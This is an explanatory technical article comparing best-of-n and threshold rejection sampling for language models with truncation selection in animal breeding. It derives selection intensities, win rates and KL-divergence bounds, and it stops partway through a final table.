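# Best-of-n sampling and rejection sampling as truncation selection on a base model

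## Background: sampling from a language model and the breeder's equation

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better text from a language model without changing the model. A program draws n separate outputs for the same prompt, scores each one and returns the highest scorer. Threshold rejection sampling has the same aim, but the program keeps drawing until an output scores above a fixed cut-off, then returns that output.

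Animal breeders have long done something similar. A breeder who wants heavier cattle weighs the herd, breeds only from the animals above a certain weight, and uses a short formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how much heavier the calves will be. Both sampling methods also select the top of a measured population, so the equation should help us work out how much they gain and where the gains stop. How much it helps depends on which quantities in sampling correspond to which terms in the equation.

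### Outputs, probabilities and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, stopping when it picks the token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs for each prompt. The model before any selection is the base model, which many papers call the "reference policy", and its distribution p(y) over the possible outputs y for a prompt is the base distribution.

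The sampler's settings count as part of the base distribution. The main one is temperature, which flattens the token probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew their best-of-n candidates at temperature 0.7, but used temperature 0 for the final comparisons between their models. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token, so all n outputs are identical and best-of-n has no effect, just as selective breeding has no effect in a herd of identical animals.

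The score is the reward, and it usually comes from an automatic checker or a reward model. A checker can give 1 to a correct output and 0 to a wrong one, for instance by comparing the final number in a maths solution with the known answer. Where no such check exists, developers train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons. People choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and the network learns to score outputs so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a scale on which a one-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

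People want true quality, which differs from both kinds of reward. Stiennon and colleagues point out that their reward model has limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons over a narrow range of summaries.

### Best-of-n, and what people mean by "rejection sampling"

Best-of-n entered language-model work as a secondary method. Stiennon and colleagues were using reinforcement learning to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and they tried best-of-n as a simple alternative, which they called "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". They added some of the selected summaries, with n between 8 and 512, to the training data for later reward models. They also raised n as high as 2,048 to see which automatic metrics still picked good summaries under heavy selection.

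Best-of-n sampling was the main method in Nakano and colleagues' work a year later. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. This required extra computation for every question. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

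Both groups also called this procedure "rejection sampling", which is unfortunate, because the term has at least three other meanings.

Threshold rejection sampling draws outputs from the base model until one clears a fixed cut-off. If a fraction a of the model's outputs clears it, this takes 1/a draws on average. Best-of-n fixes the number of draws instead, so the score an output needs to be selected varies from batch to batch.

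In statistics, rejection sampling has an older meaning, the accept-reject method. It uses a distribution p(y) that is easy to sample to produce samples from a target distribution t(y) that is hard to sample directly. The method requires a constant M large enough that t(y) ≤ M·p(y) for every y. Each output is drawn from p and kept with probability t(y) / (M·p(y)); otherwise it is discarded and another is drawn. The kept outputs follow t exactly. An output does not need a high score to be kept, and good outputs are often discarded at random. Threshold rejection sampling is the special case in which the target is the base distribution restricted to outputs above the cut-off. Then M is 1/a, and the probability of keeping an output is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. Best-of-n as people run it does not fit this method, because whether an output is kept depends on the other outputs in its batch.

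The remaining meaning of "rejection sampling" involves training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the name to the statisticians' method but uses it for a procedure that changes the model's weights. The developer generates completions for a set of prompts (10 to 30 or more per prompt in successful cases), scores them with a reward model, keeps the top ones, and fine-tunes the starting model to imitate them. An unambiguous name for this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert separates it from best-of-n because best-of-n doesn't change the model, yet the same chapter lists WebGPT among the works that use rejection sampling, and WebGPT's version was best-of-n with no training on the selected answers. Readers who see only "rejection sampling" in a paper therefore have to check whether the weights changed.

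### KL divergence and the RLHF objective

Selection makes some outputs likelier than they were under the base model and others less likely. The usual measure of how far the new distribution q has moved from the base distribution p is the KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log[ q(y) / p(y) ]

The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

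A toy case from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, makes this concrete. A model has only two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. Best-of-2 returns the bad output only when both draws are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so the new probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The divergence is

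0.75 · log(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats,

whereas the formula that most papers quote for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.193, because it is only an upper bound. With n = 4 the good output has probability 15/16 and the divergence is 0.459 nats. However large n gets, the divergence never passes log 2, about 0.693, which is its value when the good output is certain.

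KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping q and p in the best-of-2 case gives 0.144 instead of 0.131. If an output had positive probability under q but zero probability under p, KL(q‖p) would be infinite. Best-of-n and rejection sampling cannot cause this, because they only return outputs the base model produced.

Developers watch this number because they take a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept most of its original abilities. It also appears in the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that trains a model against a reward learned from human judgements:

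maximise (mean reward under q) − β · KL(q‖p)

The constant β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. The exact solution is the exponential tilt, which reweights the base distribution in proportion to exp(reward/β). Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

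They optimised this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO draws outputs from the current model, scores them by the reward minus the penalty, and adjusts the weights slightly so that outputs that scored higher than expected become more likely and the others less likely. It then repeats the cycle with the updated model.

### The breeder's equation

In truncation selection, a breeder keeps only the animals that score above a cut-off on a measured trait. Suppose a herd's weights at one year are scaled so that each sex averages 100, with a standard deviation a little over 14. If the weights follow a normal curve and the breeder keeps the top fifth, the cut-off is about 112 and the selected animals average about 120. The selection differential S is the selected animals' mean minus the whole herd's mean, so S is about 20. Dividing S by the standard deviation gives the selection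 intensity i, which is about 1.4. On a normal curve, i depends only on the proportion kept, so breeders can use it to compare selection on traits with different units.

The calves will not average 120. Some of the selected animals were heavy because they had the better pasture, or because the scales erred in their favour, and none of that passes to a calf. Others owed their weight to a lucky combination of genes, which breaks up when each parent hands on a random half of its own. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the additive effects of genes, meaning the effects that parents do pass on regardless of the combination. (The symbol stands for the share itself; there is nothing to square.) It describes a particular herd in particular conditions, and the same cattle on more uneven pasture would have a lower h². The breeder's equation is

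R = h²S

where R, the response to selection, is the mean of the offspring minus the mean of the whole parent generation. If h² is 0.3, then R = 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the calves average 106.

That figure assumes that the breeder selected both parents. If the breeder selected only one, the response would halve, as *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* notes for crops whose pollen the breeder does not control, and the calves would average 103. The figure also assumes narrow-sense heritability. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of oaks, used broad-sense heritability because it had no controlled crosses. Broad-sense heritability counts every genetic effect, including combinations that offspring do not necessarily inherit. Researchers can also use the equation to estimate h². In *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic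 architecture of shoot branching*, the experimenters selected plants over ten generations, measured S and R in each, and estimated h² from the slope of R against S.

Since S equals i times the standard deviation σ, the response is also h² · i · σ. Breeders often divide this by the length of a generation to get progress per year. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* uses that version to recommend measuring the trait more accurately, shortening the breeding cycle, or raising i by keeping fewer individuals or testing more candidates. Raising n in best-of-n increases i by testing more candidates while still keeping one.

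### What corresponds to what

| In the herd | In sampling |
|---|---|
| The herd before selection | The base distribution for one prompt |
| One animal | One output |
| The measured trait | The reward |
| Proportion kept | 1/n for best-of-n; the acceptance rate for threshold rejection |
| Selection differential S | Mean reward of the returned outputs minus mean reward of the base model's outputs |
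| Selection intensity i | S in standard deviations of the reward |
| Offspring | None when the weights stay fixed |
| Heritability h² | None when the weights stay fixed |

The row for S needs care because S depends on the reward scale, while best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs. Stretching the top of the scale would change the mean reward, and therefore S, without changing which outputs are chosen. Breeders can measure a trait in kilograms, but a reward model's points have no such fixed meaning, so a selection differential in those points is only as informative as the scale.

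The last two rows mark a real gap. The breeder's equation is about the next generation, and best-of-n has no next generation: the program hands over the very output that it scored. An identity from evolutionary theory, the Price equation, shows what drops out. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it for any two sets with a mapping between them, and stresses that they need not be ancestors and descendants. Let p be the share of each type in the first set, q the share of the second set that derives from that type, z the type's trait value, and Δz the difference between the value among its descendants and its own. Then

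change in the mean = Σ (q − p) · z + Σ q · Δz

The first sum is the effect of selection, and the second includes every change that happens in transmission. In the herd, the first sum is the selection differential, 20. The second is −14, the part of the parents' advantage that the calves do not inherit, so the total is 6. In the two-output example, best-of-2 raises the mean reward from 0.5 to 0.75. The first sum is 0.25 and the second is zero, because best-of-2 returns the chosen output unchanged.

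Setting h² = 1 in the breeder's equation gives the right gain in reward for best-of-n, but it wrongly suggests inheritance. Best-of-n leaves the base model unchanged, so every call samples from the same distribution, whereas a breeder's gains build up over generations. The gain in reward may also overstate the gain in true quality, because part of a high score can come from the reward model's errors. Only rejection-sampling fine-tuning produces something like offspring, because it trains a new model on the selected outputs. That model's outputs may score higher or lower on average than the examples it learned from.

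## How best-of-n and threshold rejection select among outputs

Best-of-n and threshold rejection return outputs exactly as the base model wrote them, so all they can change is how often each output appears. If the base model produces output y with probability p(y) and the method returns it with probability q(y), the weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) is the factor by which selection multiplies that output's frequency. The weights average 1 over the base distribution, because the new probabilities must still add up to 1. In these terms the Price equation's first sum, the selection differential, becomes

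S = Σ p(y) · [w(y) − 1] · r(y)

where r(y) is the reward. This is the covariance between weight and reward across the base model's outputs, so a method gains more reward the more of its weight it puts on high scorers.

### The weight each method gives an output

Suppose a fraction a of the base model's outputs clears the cut-off in threshold rejection sampling. The sampler returns an output y above the cut-off on the first draw with probability p(y), on the second with probability (1 − a) · p(y), since the first draw has to fail, on the third with probability (1 − a)² · p(y), and so on. These probabilities add up to p(y)/a. Outputs above the cut-off therefore have weight 1/a and outputs below it have weight 0, a result that Beirami and colleagues also derive, under the name "rewind-and-repeat". This is exactly truncation selection, as when a breeder keeps the top tenth of a herd, which makes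 each kept animal ten times as common among the parents as it was in the herd and removes the others.

For best-of-n, it helps to replace each output's reward with its quantile u, the fraction of base draws that score no higher. If no two outputs tie, the quantile of a single base draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, and that has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·u^(n−1). A single base draw has density 1 everywhere, so

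w(u) = n · u^(n−1)

With n = 10, the best output becomes ten times as common and the median output about fifty times rarer. Outputs below the 77th percentile become less common, but none above the very bottom disappear. About 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the outputs that best-of-10 returns come from outside the base model's top tenth, and a threshold set to keep only the top tenth would exclude all of them.

Language-model outputs are discrete and their rewards often tie, which changes the formula a little. *BOND* (2024), which concerns training a model to imitate best-of-n, gives the exact weight when the program breaks ties in favour of the earlier draw. Let L be the probability that a base draw scores no higher than y, and s the probability that it scores strictly lower, divided by L. Then

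w(y) = L^(n−1) · (1 + s + s² + … + s^(n−1))

When y and the outputs tied with it are rare, s is close to 1 and the bracket is close to n, so the formula approximately reduces to the smooth one. In the two-output example from the background section, the good output has L = 1 and s = 1/2, so best-of-2 gives it weight 1.5 and raises its probability from 1/2 to 3/4, as before. The bad output keeps weight 1/2.

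Best-of-n is equivalent to threshold rejection with a cut-off that varies randomly from batch to batch. *On the theory of artificial selection in finite populations* describes the same effect in herds. Breeders can treat the truncation point as constant in an infinite population, but in a finite one it is a random variable that depends on which individuals are present. For best-of-n, the runner-up's score can serve as the cut-off. Given the runner-up's quantile v, the winner is a base draw from above v, which is what threshold rejection with a = 1 − v would return. The density of v is n(n−1) · v^(n−2) · (1 − v), and averaging the threshold weight 1/(1 − v) over every v below u gives the best-of-n weight, n·u^(n−1).

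Geneticists already call the batch version "truncation". *The infinitesimal model with dominance* simulates "strong truncation selection" by generating two possible offspring from each pair of parents and keeping the one with the larger trait value, which is best-of-2.

### Selection intensities for a normal reward

If the reward follows a normal curve, both methods have a selection intensity that anyone can look up. For a threshold x standard deviations above the mean, the intensity is the mean of the part of the curve beyond x, and this works out at

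i = φ(x) / a

where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. *Selection Theory*, a set of lecture slides on animal breeding, works through the case of keeping the top 10%: the cut-off is at 1.282, the height there is 0.1755, and i is 1.755.

Kimura and Crow (1978), in *Effect of overall phenotypic selection on genetic change at individual loci*, showed that the ratio of height to proportion kept also predicts how truncation affects a single gene. A gene variant's advantage equals that ratio multiplied by its average excess, which is roughly the amount by which its carriers exceed the population mean. The formula uses the height of the trait's actual distribution, which need not be normal. By the same arithmetic, a rare turn of phrase that adds a tenth of a standard deviation to a normal reward should be about 18% more common among the top 10% of outputs than in the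 base model.

For best-of-n, the intensity is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws:

i = ∫ z · n · Φ(z)^(n−1) · φ(z) dz

Here Φ(z) is the quantile of z, so the integral is the average of z under the weight n·u^(n−1). This integral is well known in genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions to a problem by repeated selection and recombination. In tournament selection, the program samples s individuals at random and copies the best one into the breeding pool. Cantú-Paz's *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* gives the intensity of a tournament as the expected maximum of s normal draws, which is 0.5642 for s = 2.

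| n | Best-of-n | Threshold keeping the top 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.271 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 1.755 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 1.968 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 2.665 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.367 |

In both columns, the gains shrink quickly as selection gets stricter. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the best-of-n value by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by about another three-quarters. Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a breeding table simplified from a standard textbook, lists an intensity of only 3.960 when the breeder keeps one animal in 10,000.

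These numbers predict how fast selection works in practice, at least in a simple case. Cantú-Paz ran genetic algorithms on strings of 500 bits, scoring each string by its number of ones. The predicted time to converge was (π/2) · √500 / i generations, or about 62 generations for tournaments of two that replace the whole population. The results, averaged over 30 runs per setting, confirmed the predictions. *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* reports similar accuracy on the same problem over a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

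The two methods in each row of the table use the same number of draws on average, n, yet threshold rejection always gains more. Suppose a breeder with 100 cattle needs ten parents. Picking the ten heaviest gives an intensity of 1.730. Dividing the herd at random into ten pens of ten and picking the heaviest animal in each gives 1.539, the best-of-10 figure. If a good animal is one that would rank in the top tenth of a very large herd, about 35% of pens contain none, and the breeder has to accept a worse one. Another 26% contain two or more, and the breeder has to turn good animals away. Threshold rejection avoids both problems because it draws more when outputs are poor and stops early when a good one appears.

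Breeders correct for this when they select from small groups. The formula on the *Selection Theory* slides, due to Burrows, subtracts

(N − k) / [2k · (N + 1) · i]

from the infinite-population intensity i when k animals are kept out of N. For 10 out of 100 it takes off 0.025, which gives the 1.730 above. For 1 out of 10 it takes off 0.233 and gives 1.522, within about 1% of the exact value for best-of-10. The slides have a further correction for candidates whose estimated values are correlated because they are siblings. Best-of-n doesn't need that one, since its draws for a given prompt are independent.

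When rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a threshold that keeps the top 15.4% of outputs matches the mean reward of best-of-10 and needs only 6.5 draws on average for each output it keeps. Cantú-Paz warns that methods with the same selection intensity are not equivalent in all respects, because intensity describes only the mean. In this example, the standard deviation of the selected outputs' rewards is 0.59 for best-of-10 and 0.44 for the threshold.

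### How the reward's tail sets the growth

The figures so far assume a normally distributed reward, but rewards can follow other distributions. The exponential distribution, whose upper tail thins out more slowly, is the easiest to work out. If n light bulbs have exponential lifetimes averaging 1, a bulb that is still working can be expected to last as much longer as a new one. On average, the first failure comes after 1/n, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on, until the last bulb outlives the one before it by 1. The longest lifetime, like the highest of n rewards, therefore has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to log n + 0.58. Since the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, the selection intensity is about log n − 0.42.

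Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends this result to other rewards by writing any reward as a non-decreasing function of an exponential variable. Because the function preserves order, the best of n rewards is the function applied to the largest of n exponential draws. The largest draw grows like log n whatever the reward is, and the shape of the function determines how much the best reward grows as a result.

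For a reward uniform between 0 and 1, the expected maximum of n draws is n/(n + 1), so the gain over the mean levels off and never exceeds 1/2, or 1.73 standard deviations. For a normal reward, the gain keeps growing with n and is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations. This is because the chance that a draw is more than z standard deviations above the mean falls off roughly as exp(−z²/2), and the best of n draws is near the point where that chance is 1/n.

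| n | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 |

At n = 2, the shape of the reward distribution hardly matters, and a uniform reward gains slightly more than an exponential one. At n = 1,000, the exponential reward gains nearly four times as many standard deviations as the uniform one. A developer who measures the mean and standard deviation of the reward can therefore predict the gain from a few draws fairly well, but needs to know the distribution's upper tail to predict the gain from a thousand.

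For a normally distributed reward, √(2 log n) describes how the expected best-of-n reward grows with n better than it describes the reward's size. At n = 1,000 it gives 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, while the true value is 3.24. Mroueh proves a tighter upper bound, σ · √(2 · [log n − (n − 1)/n]), where the bracketed term is the usual upper bound on best-of-n's KL divergence. At n = 1,000 this gives 3.44 standard deviations. The bound holds for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and heavier tails allow faster growth.

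An automatic checker that returns 0 or 1 is a reward that saturates. Reward models are harder to classify. Mroueh points out that most of them end in a linear layer, which doesn't limit the score, so assuming a bounded reward would be unrealistic. The point at which high scores become rare depends on the prompt and the base model, and has to be measured.

### The win rate against a single base sample

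Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs, so it also makes sense to measure its selection by the win rate, which doesn't depend on the reward's scale. The win rate is how often the selected output scores higher than one fresh draw from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win.

Without ties, an output at quantile u beats a fraction u of base draws, so the win rate is the selected output's average quantile. For best-of-n that is

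∫ u · n·u^(n−1) du = n / (n + 1)

Beirami and colleagues derive best-of-n's win rate without calculus. If we draw n + 1 outputs, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each output is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

Ties can only lower best-of-n's win rate. Suppose k of the n + 1 draws share the top score. If k is 1, the opponent is that draw, and wins, with probability 1/(n + 1). If k is 2 or more, the opponent is among the top draws with probability k/(n + 1) and then gets half a win, so its expected share is k/(2(n + 1)), which is at least 1/(n + 1). Best-of-n's win rate is therefore at most n/(n + 1) for any reward and base model. In the two-output example, best-of-2 wins 62.5% of the time, against a bound of 66.7%, and the win rate stays below 75% however large n is.

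The shortfall depends on how concentrated the base distribution is. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no single output has a base probability above δ, the win rate falls short of n/(n + 1) by at most (n − 1) · δ/2. With n = 10 and δ = 0.001, that is less than half a percentage point. Long answers usually meet this condition easily. But the base model's outputs vary little for one of the prompts in their experiments, "What is the capital of France?" If the highest-scoring answer to such a question has a base probability of 0.8, selection cannot raise the win rate above 60%, because most of the comparisons are ties.

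Best-of-n improves rewards across the whole range, not only on average. Mroueh proves that the reward under best-of-n is at least as high as the base model's at every quantile. With continuous rewards, the median output of best-of-10 is at the base model's 93rd percentile, and 90% of outputs are above the 79th.

When threshold rejection keeps the top fraction a of outputs, the selected output's quantile is uniform between 1 − a and 1, so the win rate is 1 − a/2. Keeping the top tenth gives a win rate of 95%, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10. Best-of-n would need 19 draws to reach 95%. In general, a threshold matches best-of-n's win rate when it keeps the top 2/(n + 1) of outputs, which takes (n + 1)/2 draws on average, or about half as many as best-of-n.

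All of these win rates count the output with the higher reward as the winner. The bound for best-of-64 is 98.5%, well above the 68% that WebGPT's best-of-64 answers achieved with human judges.

### Why truncation gains the most

Thresholds have performed best in every comparison so far, for a reason long known in population genetics. *Efficiency of truncation selection* (Crow and Kimura, 1979) describes truncation as the most efficient form of directional selection. For a given fraction kept, no other scheme moves the trait's mean further.

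The matching statement for outputs has a short proof. Let w* be the threshold weights, 1/a above the cut-off c and 0 below it, and let w be any other weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/a. The difference between the two mean rewards is

Σ p · (w* − w) · r = Σ p · (w* − w) · (r − c)

Subtracting c makes no difference, because both sets of weights average 1. For an output above the cut-off, w* is at the cap, so neither w* − w nor r − c is negative. For an output below it, w* is zero, so neither factor is positive. Every term in the sum is then zero or more, and w cannot gain more reward than w*. (If several outputs tie exactly at the cut-off, accepting some of them at random makes up the right fraction.)

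The cap on weights corresponds to a limit on the average number of draws. Suppose a procedure draws outputs one at a time, decides when to stop using only what it has drawn so far, and returns one of them. If it makes m draws on average, output y turns up m · p(y) times on average, and the procedure cannot return y more often than that. No output can therefore have a weight above m. Best-of-n makes n draws, so its weights never exceed n, and keeping the top 1/n must gain at least as much reward as best-of-n on any reward distribution. For an exponential reward, keeping the top tenth gains 2.30 standard deviations and best-of-10 gains 1.93. For a uniform reward, they gain 1.56 and 1.42. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that threshold sampling raises reward more for a given amount of computation.

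Best-of-n is not much less efficient than the threshold, except when n is small. When reward is normally distributed, it achieves 71% of the threshold's gain at n = 2, 88% at n = 10 and 94% at n = 100. Crow and Kimura similarly found that efficiency did not fall greatly when they replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, in which fitness rose linearly over one or two standard deviations of the trait. Best-of-10 has about as gradual a cut-off, since its weight climbs from 1 to 9 over roughly one and a half standard deviations of reward.

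They also compared truncation with fitness strictly proportional to the trait. Proportional selection is weak because its weights are r divided by the mean reward, which by the covariance formula for S makes its intensity the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the herd in the background section, this intensity is about 0.14, a tenth of what the breeder achieved by keeping the top fifth.

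Threshold rejection's advantage depends on choosing the right cut-off, which differs from prompt to prompt. A single cut-off for all prompts might accept half the outputs for an easy question and one in 10,000 for a hard one. Even with a well-chosen cut-off, the number of draws varies. If the threshold keeps the top tenth of outputs, about 4% of requests still have no acceptable output after 30 draws. Best-of-n doesn't require knowledge of the reward distribution, and it can generate all n outputs at once. Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n gives the better trade-off when the budget limits KL divergence instead of the number of draws.

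## The KL divergence that selection costs

The KL divergence of a selection method is the average of log w over the outputs it returns, where w is the weight from the previous section. Both methods have simple weights, so their divergences have short formulas. The best-of-n formula gives far too high a value for some prompts, although many papers treat it as exact.

### Deriving the two formulas

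Threshold rejection is the easier case. Every output it returns has weight 1/a, where a is the fraction of the base model's outputs that clear the cut-off, so the average of log w is

KL = log(1/a) = −log a

Keeping the top tenth of outputs gives a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the base model, and each halving of the fraction kept, a, adds another 0.69. The divergence is exactly −log a for any reward, with or without ties. A developer who doesn't know a can estimate the divergence by counting the draws each request takes. If the sampler accepts an output on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) has expected value −log a, as Beirami and colleagues prove, so the developer can average this sum over many requests. A request accepted on the fourth draw contributes 1.83 to the average, and one accepted on the first contributes 0.

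For best-of-n, suppose that rewards are continuous and never tie. The winner's quantile u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also its weight, so

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log[n·u^(n−1)] du

The logarithm splits into log n and (n − 1) · log u. The density integrates to 1, which leaves

KL = log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

Since n·u^(n−1) is the derivative of uⁿ, integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = [uⁿ · log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n

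and therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It would be log n if every winner had the largest possible weight, n, but winners often come from a little further down the distribution, where the weights are smaller. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao's 2022 post for OpenAI, describes log n as the natural guess, because best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution.

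| n | Best-of-n (nats) | Threshold keeping the top 1/n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

For the same average number of draws, a threshold gains more reward than best-of-n, but its KL divergence from the base model is up to 1 nat larger. To match the divergence of best-of-10, a threshold would have to keep the top 25% of outputs instead of the top 10%. For large n, the matching fraction is about 2.7/n.

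### Why the reward, the prompt and the model drop out

The derivation uses only the fact that a single draw from the base model is equally likely to land at any quantile, which is true of every continuous distribution. Changing the reward, the prompt or the model can change which outputs rank highest, but not the weight at each quantile, so the KL divergence stays the same. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that the average KL divergence over any set of prompts is therefore the same too.

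Likewise, if a breeder keeps only the heaviest tenth of a herd as parents, the KL divergence of the parents from the whole herd is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Selecting the top tenth by milk yield or horn length would give the same divergence.

This makes best-of-n unusually convenient to study, since anyone who knows n can calculate the divergence without running the model. The divergence of the exponential tilt, by contrast, depends on both β and the distribution of rewards. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, developers have to estimate the divergence from samples.

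### Why the formula is only an upper bound

A language model's outputs are discrete, so each one occupies a range of quantiles as wide as its base probability. Best-of-n multiplies that probability by a single factor, the average of n·u^(n−1) over the quantiles u in the range. The formula instead uses a weight that rises within the range, and it includes that rise in the divergence.

In the two-output example from the background section, the good output occupies the upper half of the quantiles. With n = 10, the smooth weight climbs from 0.02 to 10 across that half, whereas the good output has one weight, 1.998. Best-of-10 returns the bad output with probability 1/1,024, so the true divergence is

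(1,023/1,024) · log(1,023/512) + (1/1,024) · log(1/512) ≈ 0.691 − 0.006 = 0.685 nats

The formula gives 1.40, about twice the true value. At n = 1,000 it gives 5.91, while the true value is still below its limit of log 2.

These figures also apply to any prompt for which an automatic checker passes half of the outputs, even if no two outputs have the same text, because best-of-n gives all passing outputs the same weight. More generally, if a fraction a of outputs passes, the divergence cannot exceed −log a.

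Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is never too low, and they bound how much too high it can be. If no output has a base probability above δ, and no two outputs have the same reward, the error is at most

2n(n − 1) · δ

With n = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.0002 nats. The proof gives a slightly sharper bound by replacing δ with the chance that two base draws are identical. This sharper bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws, so a developer can get a rough idea of the error by counting duplicates.

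Gui and colleagues argue that the correction hardly matters in practice because a language model has many possible responses, each with a low probability. That is reasonable for long, open-ended answers scored by a reward model, but not for short answers or pass/fail checks. If the best answer has base probability ε, the divergence is at most log(1/ε), but the formula grows with log n, so its error grows without limit. For ε = 0.8, the divergence is at most 0.22 nats, which the formula already exceeds at n = 3. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at n of about 20.

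The divergence can also rise in steps, whereas the formula rises smoothly. One of their constructed examples has five outputs, of which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. Increasing n soon makes the second-best output almost certain, and the divergence levels off near log 4, or 1.39 nats. It climbs again only when n approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear, and its limit is log 10,000, or 9.21 nats.

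The true KL divergence of best-of-n is at most the value the formula gives, so papers that plotted reward against the formula did not overstate how well best-of-n performs. More recent theory, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), uses the formula as an upper bound.

### An estimator for concentrated distributions

For cases where the formula fails, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs one extra quantity, the base probability ε of the output that best-of-n returned:

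(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] / ε}

This is the divergence that best-of-n would have if the returned output were the best one possible, occupying the top ε of the quantiles, and the rest of the distribution were smooth. It reduces to the usual formula when nε is tiny and approaches log(1/ε) when nε is large. In the two-output example with n = 10, it gives 0.687, compared with the true value of 0.685.

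The estimate always lies between zero and the formula. In tens of thousands of random numerical tests, its average appeared to be an upper bound on the true divergence, but nobody has proved that it always is. The estimate can vary a lot between batches if a rare, high-scoring output sometimes turns up, so it is best to average it over several batches.

The estimator assumes that no two outputs have the same reward, which makes it unsuitable for pass/fail checkers. A long correct solution might have a base probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the estimator would then return the formula's value even if half of all solutions pass and the true divergence is below 0.7. Setting ε to the pass rate instead of the probability of the text fixes this.

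### A proof that covers ties and other divergences

Mroueh's proof of the same upper bound allows tied rewards and infinitely many possible outputs. It uses the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two random quantities through the same process cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions. For example, rounding people's heights to the nearest metre can make it harder, but never easier, to tell from a person's height which of two towns they come from.

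The proof uses the previous section's result that any reward is a non-decreasing function of an exponential variable, so the best of n rewards is that function applied to the largest of n exponential draws. The divergence between the largest draw and a single draw is log n − (n − 1)/n, because substituting u = 1 − exp(−x) turns it into the integral above. The inequality applies to turning the exponential variable into a reward and the reward into a text, so the divergence between texts is at most the divergence between the draws.

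The last step needs a random procedure that, given only the reward, produces texts with the right distribution for both the base model and best-of-n. Such a procedure exists if best-of-n ignores the content of outputs when breaking ties.

The bound becomes an equality when each output has its own reward, there are infinitely many outputs, and the cumulative distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing. Text never quite meets these conditions, because there are only countably many strings and some of them must have positive probability. The formula therefore always overestimates the KL divergence at least slightly.

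The same argument works for other measures of the distance between two distributions:

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)² / (2n − 1) | 4.26 | 499 |
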